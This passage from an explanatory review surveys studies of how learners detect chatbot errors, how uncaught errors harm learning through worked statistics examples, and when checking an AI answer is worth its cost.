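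The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that assignment to groups was not fully random. Li and colleagues used Bayesian causal inference to estimate how much of the difference the errors caused. Other differences between the groups may account for some of the gap of 30 points or more, but probably not all of it. The errors also concerned the topic the learners were practising. A mistake in a side remark would presumably have done less harm.

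The 15% figure includes only reported errors, and learners can notice an error without reporting it. The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how many errors they noticed. If learners who noticed an error did as well as the control group, at about 63%, and those who missed it got every problem wrong, learners would have had to notice about 44% of the errors to average 27.5% (0.44 × 63 ≈ 27.5). Learners who missed an error must have got some problems right anyway, which lowers the estimate. Some who noticed an error may still not have known the right answer, which raises it. The true detection rate was probably higher than 15%, but the scores are hard to explain if learners noticed most of the errors.

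In surveys and interviews, participants gave several reasons for missing errors. Some checked an answer only if it seemed to conflict with what they already knew, which Li points out may not work for people whose prior knowledge is limited or wrong. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them, and accepted its answers without checking. Participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported errors more often. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up experiment, adds cognitive overload (having too much to take in at once) and a preference for short-term gains. These reasons help explain why the textbook and the search engines made so little difference, since learners who don't suspect an error have no reason to consult them.

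People who had used chatbots less were less likely to report errors, as were non-native English speakers. Women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics lost more marks on the practice problems when they met errors.

Low prior knowledge therefore went with larger losses, but Stevens News does not list it among the traits that went with fewer reports. This fits poorly with the argument that knowledge lets people spot errors. Everyone was studying introductory material, so participants may have differed too little in knowledge for an effect on reporting to show. Or better-prepared learners may sometimes have ignored a false answer and solved the problem their own way without reporting anything, so their knowledge would have protected their scores without raising the number of reports.

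### Engineering students and GPT-5.1's solutions

Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, found a far higher detection rate. They surveyed 38 engineering students who had taken, or were taking, a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism. Each student saw four multiple-choice physics problems, each with an answer and a brief explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The students were told not to use AI tools. They marked each solution correct or incorrect and rated their confidence on a three-point scale.

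| Problem | GPT-5.1's solution | Students who judged it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, question 1 | Wrong | 36 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism, question 1 | Wrong | 34 of 38 |
| Mechanics, question 2 | Right | 34 of 38 |
| Electricity and magnetism, question 2 | Right | 26 of 38 |

Altogether, students rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgments (92%) and accepted the right ones in 60 of 76 (79%). These counts contradict Deutsch and Oca's statement at one point that students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions. The 92% hit rate and 21% false alarm rate give a d′ of about 2.2, close to the expert's 2.5 in the worked example.

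Most of the students' confidence ratings were high, whether or not the judgment was correct. Students reported high confidence in several of the six cases where they accepted a wrong solution, so they could not have used their certainty to decide which solutions to check.

Students who used AI more often tended to judge fewer of the four solutions correctly (rank correlation −0.36). Deutsch and Oca describe this as lower accuracy in detecting hallucinations. But the score combines all four judgments, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent users may have missed more errors, or they may have rejected more correct solutions. Students who were more confident that they could spot hallucinations also tended to do worse, but this correlation (−0.30) was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither result is strong evidence, because the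 study had only 38 students and four problems.

Before the survey, Deutsch and Oca ran GPT-5.1 on two standard tests of physics concepts. They used 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, which covers basic mechanics, and 26 from the Conceptual Survey of Electricity and Magnetism. The model received each question as a screenshot in 100 separate trials and could answer only with a letter.

| Test | Right answers | Questions right in all 100 trials | Questions never answered correctly |
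|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 1,525 of 2,000 (76%) | 11 of 20 | 3 |
| Electricity and magnetism | 1,485 of 2,600 (57%) | 11 of 26 | 2 |

On two of the mechanics questions, GPT-5.1 chose the same wrong option all 100 times. On one question about electricity and magnetism, it chose the same wrong option 87 times and never chose the right one. Both wrong solutions in the student survey came from questions where the model made the same mistake in most trials. A learner who asked such a question again would probably get the same wrong answer and might take the agreement as confirmation.

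The scores are a poor guide to how often a chatbot gets introductory physics wrong when a student types in a question. With a screenshot, the model has to read a diagram as well as do the physics, and answering with a single letter gives it no room to write out its working. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5.1. If some of the mistakes came from misreading a picture, that might help explain why students caught so many, since they could see the same picture.

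### Trainee doctors and exam answers

People with training in a subject can still miss many errors. In *Integrating AI into clinical education*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 137 trainee general practitioners from four hospitals in China, in supervised groups so that they could not look anything up. ChatGPT-4o had answered all 386 questions from a 2024 exam for attending physicians, and senior doctors had found hallucinations in 87 of the responses. Of these, 74 gave a wrong answer and 13 gave a right answer with a flawed explanation. The trainees judged a selection of ChatGPT-4o's responses, half of which were wrong, and marked each one correct, incorrect or uncertain.

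The trainees judged 55% of the responses correctly, where guessing would give about 50%. This figure covers both right and wrong responses, so it is not a detection rate. The median trainee accepted 86% of the right responses and 74% of the wrong ones, so the detection rate was 26% and the false alarm rate was 14%. Zhou and colleagues use "false alarm" for a wrong response that a trainee accepted, so their false alarm rate is 74%. The average d′ was 0.39, lower than the 0.6 of the novice in the worked example.

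ChatGPT-4o did worst on the exam's clinical cases, which describe a patient and ask several questions about diagnosis and treatment. After the senior doctors' review, its accuracy was 44.2% on these cases and 80.1% on the whole exam. The trainees also judged its responses less accurately on the clinical cases than on the other material. They applied stricter standards to these cases, so they seem to have sensed that the responses were less reliable, but they were worse at telling correct responses from wrong ones (their d′ was lower).

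Trainees who used AI more often tended to apply stricter standards. This fits the possibility that the frequent users in Deutsch and Oca's survey were too suspicious. The evidence is weak, however, because few of the trainees used AI often.

### Experts and laypeople judging the same answers

In *MedHalu*, Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared how people with and without medical training judged answers to health questions. They used GPT-3.5 to write plausible false answers to about three quarters of a set of questions that already had expert answers. One false answer gave long exposure to the cold as the main cause of pneumonia. Thirty people with a degree in health or medicine and thirty without one then judged a sample of 500 answers, with three people from each group judging each answer.

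| Source of the questions | Accuracy with medical training | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Medical experts, based on health articles | 81% | 67% |
| The public, mostly about medicines | 73% | 58% |
| The public, in longer enquiries to the US National Library of Medicine | 59% | 51% |

These figures are hard to interpret because most of the answers were false. Someone who called every answer false would score about 75%. Agarwal and colleagues also report a measure called macro recall, which here is the average of the detection rate and the share of right answers accepted. It was 0.84 for the experts and 0.75 for the laypeople on the questions based on health articles. With d for the detection rate, f for the share of right answers rejected, and three quarters of the answers false, the two measures are

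accuracy = 0.75d + 0.25(1 − f)

macro recall = [d + (1 − f)] / 2

Laypeople caught an estimated 59% of the false answers and wrongly flagged about 9% of the true ones. Experts caught about 78% of the false answers and wrongly flagged about 10% of the true ones. These estimates assume that the sample had the same mix of true and false answers as the full collection.

A detection rate of 59% is high for people with no medical training, but many of the false answers could be caught without it. About a third contradicted themselves, and another third did not fit the question. One answer listed fresh fruit and vegetables as the foods that cause most allergies, then recommended a diet of fresh fruit to avoid allergic reactions. General knowledge can expose errors like these, but it helps much less when a false answer fits the question and doesn't contradict itself.

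The gap between the two groups is more reliable than either group's score. When Agarwal and colleagues validated the collection, they reported almost perfect agreement between experts and the intended labels. That is hard to reconcile with experts scoring only 59% on one set of questions.

### Fluent writing and the signs students look for

Communication scientists at Radboud University found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers (Radboud University, *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*). This suggests that good writing can make up for false content in users' opinion, but the ratings do not show how many errors users noticed, because someone can spot a mistake and still think well of the system. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that the more conversational their chatbot was, the more likely people were to trust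 it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

Fluency can also hide errors in technical answers. Deutsch and Oca describe a 2024 study in which Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to programming questions from the website Stack Overflow. More than half of the answers were incorrect, and participants overlooked the errors in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human answers because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional.

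Many students look for signs that a fluent answer would not show. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Of the 96 usable comments, 54% described judging the answer directly. Nearly half of these mentioned answers that seemed inconsistent, illogical or unexpected, and others mentioned answers that were too long, too general or off the point. One student looked for answers far from what they expected, even when they did not know how to solve the problem.

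The remaining 46% of the comments described checking. In about 70% of these, students said they consulted another source, such as lecture slides or a textbook, and in the other 30% they said they went back to the same model, for example by repeating the question. The survey records what students say they do, so it cannot show how often either approach works.

### Why the rates differ

The table sets the detection rates side by side. The figures from Agarwal and colleagues are the estimates for questions based on health articles.

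| Study | Participants | Task | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 177 statistics learners | Solve problems and report any errors noticed | About 15% (reported) | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | 137 trainee doctors | Judge every response; half are wrong | 26% | 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 30 laypeople | Judge every answer; about three quarters are wrong | About 59% | About 9% |
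| Agarwal and colleagues | 30 people with medical training | Judge every answer; about three quarters are wrong | About 78% | About 10% |
| Deutsch and Oca | 38 engineering students | Judge every solution; half are wrong | 92% | 21% |

The statistics learners in Li and colleagues' experiment were trying to solve problems, and reporting errors was a side task. Participants in the table's other studies had to judge answers. Deutsch and Oca even asked students in their survey how well they could detect AI hallucinations before showing them any solutions. Someone studying alone gets no prompt to look for errors, so Li and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these to ordinary study.

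Asking learners to judge every answer also inflates the detection rate. A student who flipped a coin for each solution in Deutsch and Oca's survey would have caught half of the errors on average, while a statistics learner who paid no attention would have reported none. The difference between 15% and 92% therefore overstates how much better the engineering students were at spotting errors. But the instruction to judge cannot explain all of the variation in detection rates, because the trainee doctors also judged every response and caught only 26% of the wrong ones.

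The share of wrong answers matters too. When half of the solutions are wrong, learners have good reason to be suspicious. If a model were wrong 10% of the time, and the engineering students still caught wrong answers and rejected right ones at the same rates, only about 1% of the answers they accepted would be wrong, but about two thirds of those they rejected would be right. People whose suspicions are usually unfounded may well relax and then catch a smaller share of the errors. At the trainee doctors' rates, almost 9% of the accepted answers would be wrong, barely better than the 10% from accepting everything.

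The studies also differ in where the errors came from. Li and colleagues planted theirs, and Agarwal and colleagues had a model write false answers on purpose. In the other two studies, the errors arose when a model tried to answer correctly. Planted errors can be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, depending on how subtle the researchers make them. Natural errors can also be unrepresentative. Deutsch and Oca based their detection rate on only two wrong solutions, and two others might have given a very different result.

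Learners' prior knowledge, relative to the difficulty of the questions, probably explains part of the spread. The engineering students judged basic concept questions from subjects that most of them had studied. The trainee doctors knew far more medicine than a layperson, but their questions came from an exam for more advanced doctors. The statistics learners met errors in the topic they were trying to learn. This order fits the argument that people catch errors by comparing answers with what they know, but the support is weak because the studies differ in many other ways.

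### A test of prior knowledge alone

To isolate the effect of prior knowledge, researchers could recruit people who are new to a subject and randomly assign half to a lesson on it and half to an equally long lesson on something else. Everyone would then judge the same answers under the same instructions. The lesson on the subject should not include the specific facts that the false answers get wrong, or the experiment would only test whether people remember those facts. The researchers should also count false alarms and compare d′, because the lesson might only make people more suspicious.

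Participants in the studies by Li and colleagues, Deutsch and Oca, and Zhou and colleagues arrived knowing different amounts, so the researchers did not assign knowledge in this way. Agarwal and colleagues came closer, because both of their groups judged the same answers. On the questions based on health articles, the group with medical training caught about 19 percentage points more of the errors, with almost the same false alarm rate. But people with medical degrees may also differ from other people in general education or reading habits. The experts also said they had consulted websites such as the NHS's, so some of their advantage may come from checking answers well rather than from recognising errors as they read.

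*Integrating AI into clinical education* cites a similar comparison among general practitioners who used AI to help diagnose skin lesions. When the AI was wrong, most failed to reject its diagnosis, but those with knowledge of dermatology did better. These doctors were not randomly assigned to learn dermatology either, so the comparison supports a link between knowledge and catching errors but does not show how much a lesson would help a beginner.

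## What uncaught errors do to learning

Statistics learners who encountered planted errors solved less than half as many practice problems as the control group. Li and colleagues found that undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they could do the work. Other researchers have found much smaller losses. In one experiment, people whose feedback always contained an error learned more than those who received no feedback. The harm seems to depend on what the error is about and whether the learner later sees the correct answer.

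### A wrong number, a wrong step and a wrong idea

Suppose a student in an introductory statistics course asks a chatbot for the mean of 2, 4, 4, 6 and 9. The chatbot correctly explains that they should add the values and divide by how many there are, but it gives the result as 6 instead of 5. The student loses a mark. They have still learned the method and will probably get the next mean right, so the error affects later work only if they use the 6 in another calculation.

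In the second week they ask how to find the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically lie from their mean. The method is to subtract the mean from each value, square the differences, add them up, divide by one less than the number of values and take the square root. For the same five values, the squares add up to 28, dividing by 4 gives 7, and the square root of 7 is about 2.65. If the chatbot leaves out the square root and gives 7, a learner who copies the method will get nearly every standard deviation wrong until the mistake is corrected. They could notice the mistake because no value is more than 4 away from the mean, so a typical distance of 7 is impossible. One worked answer in a textbook would also reveal the missing step.

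Now suppose the chatbot gets the calculation right but tells the learner that the standard deviation measures how uncertain the mean is. In fact the standard error measures this, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values. The learner can still calculate every standard deviation correctly and get full marks in the second week.

The trouble starts in the third week, when the course reaches confidence intervals. These ranges are meant to contain the true mean and usually extend about two standard errors to each side of the sample mean. For 25 values with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 2, so the interval should extend about 4 each way. The learner uses the standard deviation instead and extends it 20 each way. In the fourth week, they use such intervals to judge whether a treatment works and miss effects that are clear in the data.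 By then they have two weeks of work to revise, and their early marks gave them no reason to look for the cause in the second week.

### Faulty explanations in maths practice

An early study found that maths hints from ChatGPT helped adults learn, but the researchers had removed the wrong answers first, as KQED reported. In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (2023), Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues also tested explanations that contained errors.

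In one experiment, 1,200 people practised standardised maths problems and then answered new questions without help. Some saw only the correct answer to each practice problem, while others also saw an explanation from GPT-4. The explanations improved test performance, most of all among people who had tried the problem before reading its explanation. In a second experiment, some explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who studied these flawed explanations learned less than people who saw correct ones, but more than people who saw only the correct answer.

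This result fits the example of the miscalculated mean. In their first experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that people did better because they adopted the strategies in the explanations, and a strategy can be sound even when the arithmetic is wrong. By the same reasoning, an explanation with a faulty strategy should do more harm. Kumar and colleagues claim only that "certain types of errors" may matter less than people had thought.

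The errors in the faulty explanations also had to cancel out the benefit of having an explanation before learners did worse than with the answer alone, and that benefit may not exist everywhere. In a newer online experiment, *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), explaining the correct answer did not reliably teach people more than showing it. The paper cites earlier research that usually favours explanations. But where a correct explanation adds little, a faulty one could easily leave learners worse off than the answer alone.

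GPT-4 dates from March 2023, so it was already old when the paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2025. Newer AI maths tutors make fewer mistakes. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in UK classrooms in May and June 2025, in which reviewers found factual errors in 5 of the 3,617 messages (about 0.14%) drafted by Google's LearnLM. Human tutors supervised the system, and the pupils worked within a set maths curriculum. The kind of mistake that Kumar and colleagues studied has probably become rarer in school maths, so their reassuring result is less relevant to the errors that remain.

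### Feedback that always contained an error

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) varied how often feedback was wrong. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, and every learner worked through twelve maths problems on a tutoring platform. Three groups received feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the messages, and the fourth received no feedback. Everyone answered the same questions before and after each lesson, and the learning gain was the difference in scores.

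| Feedback | Significant learning gain | Significantly larger gain than with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | Yes | Yes |
| Errors in half of the messages | None reported | None reported |
| Errors in every message | Yes | Yes |

The group with errors in every message spent more time on the tasks and felt more confused than the group without feedback. Learners also rated the feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the all-errors group noticed something was wrong and so thought harder about the feedback. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. Alternatively, much of the feedback may still have been useful, since a message with an error can be mostly right.

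The group with errors in half of its messages is the closest to someone using a real chatbot. Learners in this position have to judge each message, whereas those who get faulty feedback every time can soon learn to doubt all of it. The half-errors group did not gain significantly, but that does not prove it learned less than the all-errors group, especially with only about 63 people in each. Still, the all-errors group's good result is a poor guide to a model that is wrong 5% or 10% of the time, because such a model gives learners much less reason to be suspicious.

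Learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising faulty feedback, which is consistent with the argument that knowledge helps people detect errors. However, prior knowledge did not significantly change the effect of the feedback on learning gains, unlike in the statistics experiment, where learning suffered more among people who knew less.

Steinbach and colleagues conclude that learners found the feedback less useful as errors increased, although learning gains did not follow the same pattern. Their summary is inconsistent on this point, because it also reports that the all-errors group rated the feedback more useful than the other two feedback groups did. *Turning Errors into Successes* gives clearer evidence that ratings can mislead. Participants rated explanations as more effective than bare answers, even though the explanations did not reliably teach them more.

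### Mistakes that teachers use on purpose

Teachers sometimes give students an erroneous worked example, a solution with a deliberate mistake, and ask them to explain or correct it. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites research by Julie Booth and colleagues (2013), which found that algebra students gained a deeper understanding of the concepts from working on incorrect solutions than from studying correct solutions alone.

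These students knew that the solutions were wrong, but a learner who misses a hallucination does not. In *Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples*, Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl (2007) found that a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions helped students who knew the subject well, while students with little knowledge did better with correct solutions only. In the same experiment, highlighting the errors helped the weaker students. So beginners can learn from a mistake, but they may need someone to point it out.

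A general warning gives them less than that. Nagashima and colleagues tested one with 252 students aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo, who practised systems of linear equations with a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some students read a warning that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others read a notice that only asked them to read Maddox's messages carefully. Maddox's hints came from fixed rules and contained no errors, so any difference in behaviour came from the warning.

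Students who had read the warning asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, against 0.75 in the other group. Their error rate and time per step did not differ significantly. Class cancellations kept many students from taking the final test, so Nagashima and colleagues could not report whether the warning affected learning. The extra hints may mean that students were comparing one message with another, or that they felt less confident. Either way, they were asking for more help from the source they had just been told to doubt, and checking that help would have required a textbook or a calculation of their own.

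### When the correct answer is on the screen

An error that a learner misses may do no harm if the correct answer appears beside it. Before the chatbot experiment, Tiffany Li studied this with an automatic grader in a programming course at the University of Illinois. In *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), students described in plain English what short pieces of code did. The grader marked each answer right or wrong, and students saw some model answers whatever their mark. To produce more grading errors, the researchers made the grader mark every answer to two of the problems right and every answer to two others wrong.

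Students then answered slightly altered versions of the problems without feedback. The analysis included 36 students who worked alone on an online survey and 29 who worked while a researcher interviewed them.

| Student's first answer | Grader's mark | Later answer correct, survey | Later answer correct, interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 32% | 37% |
| Wrong | Right | 10% | 28% |
| Right | Right | 77% | 78% |
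| Right | Wrong | 32% | 73% |

Li, Hsu and colleagues could not randomly assign students to write wrong answers, so these raw percentages partly reflect differences between students and questions. After allowing for such differences, they still found that marking a wrong answer right harmed learning. Many students skimmed or skipped the model answers once they had a good mark. Others read them but seemed reluctant to admit that their own answer was wrong. In the survey, students flagged only 4% of these errors, though almost half of the participants said they had noticed some grading errors without reporting them. In the interviews, students recognised 32%.

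Higher-performing students noticed fewer of these errors and were hurt more by them, possibly because they were more confident in their wrong answers. This complicates the idea that knowledge protects people. A student can know a lot about programming but lack the specific knowledge needed to spot a particular mistake, and general success may make them less willing to look for it.

Marking right answers wrong also harmed students in the survey. Some reworded a good description until it was too vague to count as correct. The interviewed students showed no clear loss, and Li, Hsu and colleagues think having to explain their reasoning protected them.

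### Why the statistics learners lost so much

The grader experiment helps explain why Li's chatbot did so much damage and the faulty explanations in Kumar's experiment did so little. The statistics learners had a textbook and a search engine, but they would look up the correct answer only if they suspected an error. In Kumar's first experiment, people saw the correct answer to each problem. If the people who studied faulty explanations in the second experiment saw it too, they could notice that the explanation ended with a different number. That mismatch is easier to notice than a false statement with no correct answer beside it, although a visible answer doesn't help students who don't read it, as happened in the programming course.

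Knowing that errors were possible cannot explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues told the statistics learners to report problems and paid them to do so, yet most errors went unreported. Learners may need to know roughly where an error is, as students do with a worked example that contains a mistake. In the grader experiment, students expected the system to mark about 30% to 37% of right answers wrong, but only about 10% of wrong answers right.

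The type of error probably matters more. The planted errors in the statistics experiment were about the topic of the practice problems, whereas Kumar and colleagues included arithmetic slips, which can leave the method intact. Nobody has compared the two types using the same learners and lessons, so this is an inference.

The studies also differ in what they measured and compared. The statistics learners could use the faulty chatbot while they solved the practice problems, so some of them may have copied a false statement into an answer without believing it for long. Kumar and colleagues tested people on new questions without help, which is a better measure of what they had learned. Li and colleagues compared a faulty chatbot with an accurate one, while Steinbach's main comparison was with no feedback, and a tutor that makes mistakes can be much worse than a perfect tutor and still better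 than none.

### After a correction

Some missed errors come to light later, when a teacher marks the work or a textbook contradicts it. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, showed them the correct answer and tested them again. People were more likely to correct errors they had made with high confidence than those they had made with low confidence. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect, and a common explanation is that people pay more attention to a correction that surprises them.

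This is good news for a learner who repeats a false date from a chatbot's confident answer in class, provided that somebody corrects it. The participants' wrong answers came from their own memory, so the effect might be different for errors taken from a model. The effect also depends on surprise at being wrong. The programming students who got a good mark for a wrong answer had the correction in front of them, but nothing prompted them to read it closely.

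A correction can also fade. Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) repeated the experiment with a one-week delay and still found the hypercorrection effect. But when people had forgotten the correct answer, they tended to go back to an error they had once been sure of.

People can remember a correction and still reason from the false information. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, gave people a series of reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later correction said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did so less when the reports offered another cause, such as arson.

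Similarly, the learner with the wrong idea of a standard deviation can memorise the correct definition and still build confidence intervals the old way, because the false idea is part of how they understand the method. Telling them that the definition was wrong may not be enough. They also need an explanation of what the standard error does to replace the false idea. Li, Hsu and colleagues cite similar evidence from an experiment on simpler tasks. Participants learned nothing while their feedback was inaccurate, and they did not start learning immediately when it became accurate.

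### How few studies test learners later

Kumar and colleagues, Steinbach and colleagues, and both of Li's teams measured learning during or soon after the lesson. Their results therefore cover only the first part of the four-week example, before a false idea has had time to affect later material. Steinbach and colleagues call for research on long-term effects.

The wider research on AI in education offers little help. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed it in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). Of the 1,686 papers in their collection at the end of June 2026, 52 (about 3%) met the review's standard for strong causal evidence. The reviewers considered 868 papers for the latest update. Of these, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments, which are designed to test cause and effect, but only 32 met the standard.

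Walker and colleagues cite two US studies in which learning gains lasted between three days and a week, and a third, in US schools, that found no significant overall improvement on a delayed test. They conclude that the evidence does not yet show whether gains last longer. These studies tested whether the benefits of AI persist, not whether false beliefs do. Combining more studies would not necessarily settle either question. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit that found serious flaws in the meta-analyses of this research.

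Ethics may explain part of the shortage. At the end of the grader experiment, Li, Hsu and colleagues told students which problems had fixed marks, and later emailed the survey participants a correct grade and comments. They did this so that nobody would leave with a false belief, but a researcher who wants to know how long a false belief lasts has to delay the correction.

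## The cost of checking an answer

A learner who checks an answer against a textbook right away doesn't have to wait weeks for a teacher to correct it. But checking takes time, effort and skill, which together make up the verification burden. This burden is greater for beginners than for experts, because beginners take longer to do the same check and are less likely to find the error.

### What a check involves

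To check an answer, a learner has to decide what to check, find a source, understand it and judge whether it agrees with the answer. A lack of knowledge makes each step harder, as the false definition from the statistics course shows. The chatbot had told the learner that the standard deviation measures how uncertain the mean is, when it is the standard error that measures this.

A statistician would stop at that sentence because it looks wrong, but a learner can't tell it from the others, and there are too many to check. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, cite a finding that 88% of utterances in information-seeking tasks contain a claim worth checking. The learner also has to know when their own judgement is good enough. *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026) cites research that treats this as a separate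 skill, which depends on how well a person's confidence in judging an answer matches their ability to do so.

A statistician checking the answer would look up "standard error". The learner doesn't know this term matters, so they search for the chatbot's wording instead. Searching can make them more likely to believe an error. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments on false news in which searching online made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true. Most web pages about statistics are sound, so the danger is probably smaller for a standard topic.

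Suppose the learner finds a good textbook that defines the standard error as the standard deviation of the sampling distribution of the mean. A beginner in the second week has not yet learned about sampling distributions. But the definition contains the words "standard deviation" and "mean", so the learner may take it as support for the chatbot's false claim and become surer of that claim than before the check.

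### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule compares what a check saves on average with what it costs. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that the check reveals the error, L the cost of a false belief and c the cost of the check. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

The table applies the rule to an expert and a novice who receive the same answer. L is 60 minutes of relearning. All figures are illustrative.

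| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is wrong (p) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that the check reveals an error (d) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Cost of a false belief (L) | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Average saving (p × d × L) | 2.7 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Cost of the check (c) | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No |
| Value of L above which checking pays | 22 minutes | 250 minutes |

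Checking is worth the novice's time only when a false belief would lose them more than 250 minutes. A beginner who accepts an answer without looking it up may therefore be making a sensible choice, even though they are poor at spotting errors by reading. If a link opened the right passage and cut the novice's check to one minute, checking would become worthwhile.

People seem to rely on an AI more when checking its output takes a lot of effort, according to research cited in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026). It is also possible to check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) put language models in the position of the user and let them pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. Skipping the test was the best choice in 32 of the 74 scenarios, but six models kept paying for tests they did not need.

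### Where the rule can mislead

To use the rule, the learner must estimate p, the chance that the answer is wrong. Published tests give an average for each model, but that average covers both easy questions, such as the capital of France, and harder ones, such as an obscure date. If the chance of error on the date is 25%, checking saves the novice 6 minutes on average and is worth doing. A learner who knows which kinds of question models get wrong can use the rule reasonably well, but a beginner may not recognise that a question is obscure.

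L is harder to estimate. The false definition did the learner no harm in the second week, but by the fourth it had led to two weeks of lost work. The learner could not have told from the definition itself that later topics would depend on it, though a syllabus might have shown this.

The rule also treats a check as harmless, but a novice can misread a textbook and throw out a correct answer. Let f be the chance that a check leads the learner to reject a right answer, and M the cost of doing so. Checking then pays only when

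p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M > c

With f at 10% and M at 20 minutes, the novice loses an average of 1.9 minutes to false alarms. The check saves only 1.2 minutes, so the novice would lose time by checking even if the check itself took none.

The expert's advantage is also smaller than the table suggests, because an expert catches many errors just by reading. The expert in the earlier worked example spots 80% of errors this way and rejects 5% of right answers. Only about 1.1% of the answers the expert accepts are wrong. Checking one of these accepted answers saves about 0.6 minutes on average, less than the minute the check takes, so experts can often skip it.

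The best reason for novices to check more than the rule advises is that reading a textbook also teaches them the subject. If they would have spent four of the five minutes on that page anyway, the check adds only one minute. They can also check several answers against a single page. At 1.2 minutes saved per answer, checking five answers saves 6 minutes for 5 minutes of reading.

### How people check in practice

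Most people say they check at least some answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always checked, 51% said they checked selectively and 11% said they never did. A quarter said they decided whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error, which is roughly what the rule advises. When people did not check, it usually seemed to be because they lacked knowledge of the subject.

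The computer engineering students surveyed by Shoufan and Esmaeil described checks of very different quality. Some ran the model's code and went through it line by line, while others only asked the model what its source was or how confident it was. Two students said they could not identify hallucinations at all.

Some learners use a language model to check facts. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci, 2025) surveyed 776 people in Germany, of whom 678 used language models for everyday learning. Of these learners, 301 said they used the models for fact-checking, although 460 named misinformation as a problem with them. These answers are consistent if people use a model to check claims from elsewhere, such as social media. Nearly nine in ten learned mainly alone, so they usually had nobody with them to ask.

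Records of what people do are more informative than surveys. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. A button opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited. Of the participants, 82 consulted sources other than AI tools, such as ordinary websites, for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Participants were no more likely to consult these sources when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those with less trust in chatbots checked more. Whether people checked therefore seems to have depended more on habit than on suspicion of a particular answer.

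Visiting more of these sources was not associated with higher accuracy either. This result probably understates how much looking things up helps in ordinary study, because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which search results conflict. One question was which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress, but the wrong version of the chatbot's answer was a species of mosquito.

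People check less when they have no specific question to answer correctly. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with 10,462 people for *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). Participants researched a topic, such as growing a vegetable garden, and wrote advice for a friend. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*, only about one in four of the roughly 800 people in the experiment where ChatGPT linked to its sources clicked any of the links. People who learned from ChatGPT, with or without links, developed shallower knowledge than those who used a web search.

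The Pew Research Center found an even lower figure in browsing data from 900 US adults, as reported in Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links*. When Google displayed an AI summary, people clicked a source cited in it on 1% of visits. The two figures are not comparable because Pew counted visits, while Melumad and Yun counted people. Many Google searches also matter too little to justify a check. Still, both results suggest that a link makes checking easier without giving most people a reason to check.

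### What people do with planted misinformation

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people working with GPT-4. They ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. Participants could find errors in the ranking by using common sense, in the summary by checking the article, and in the travel advice by searching the web.

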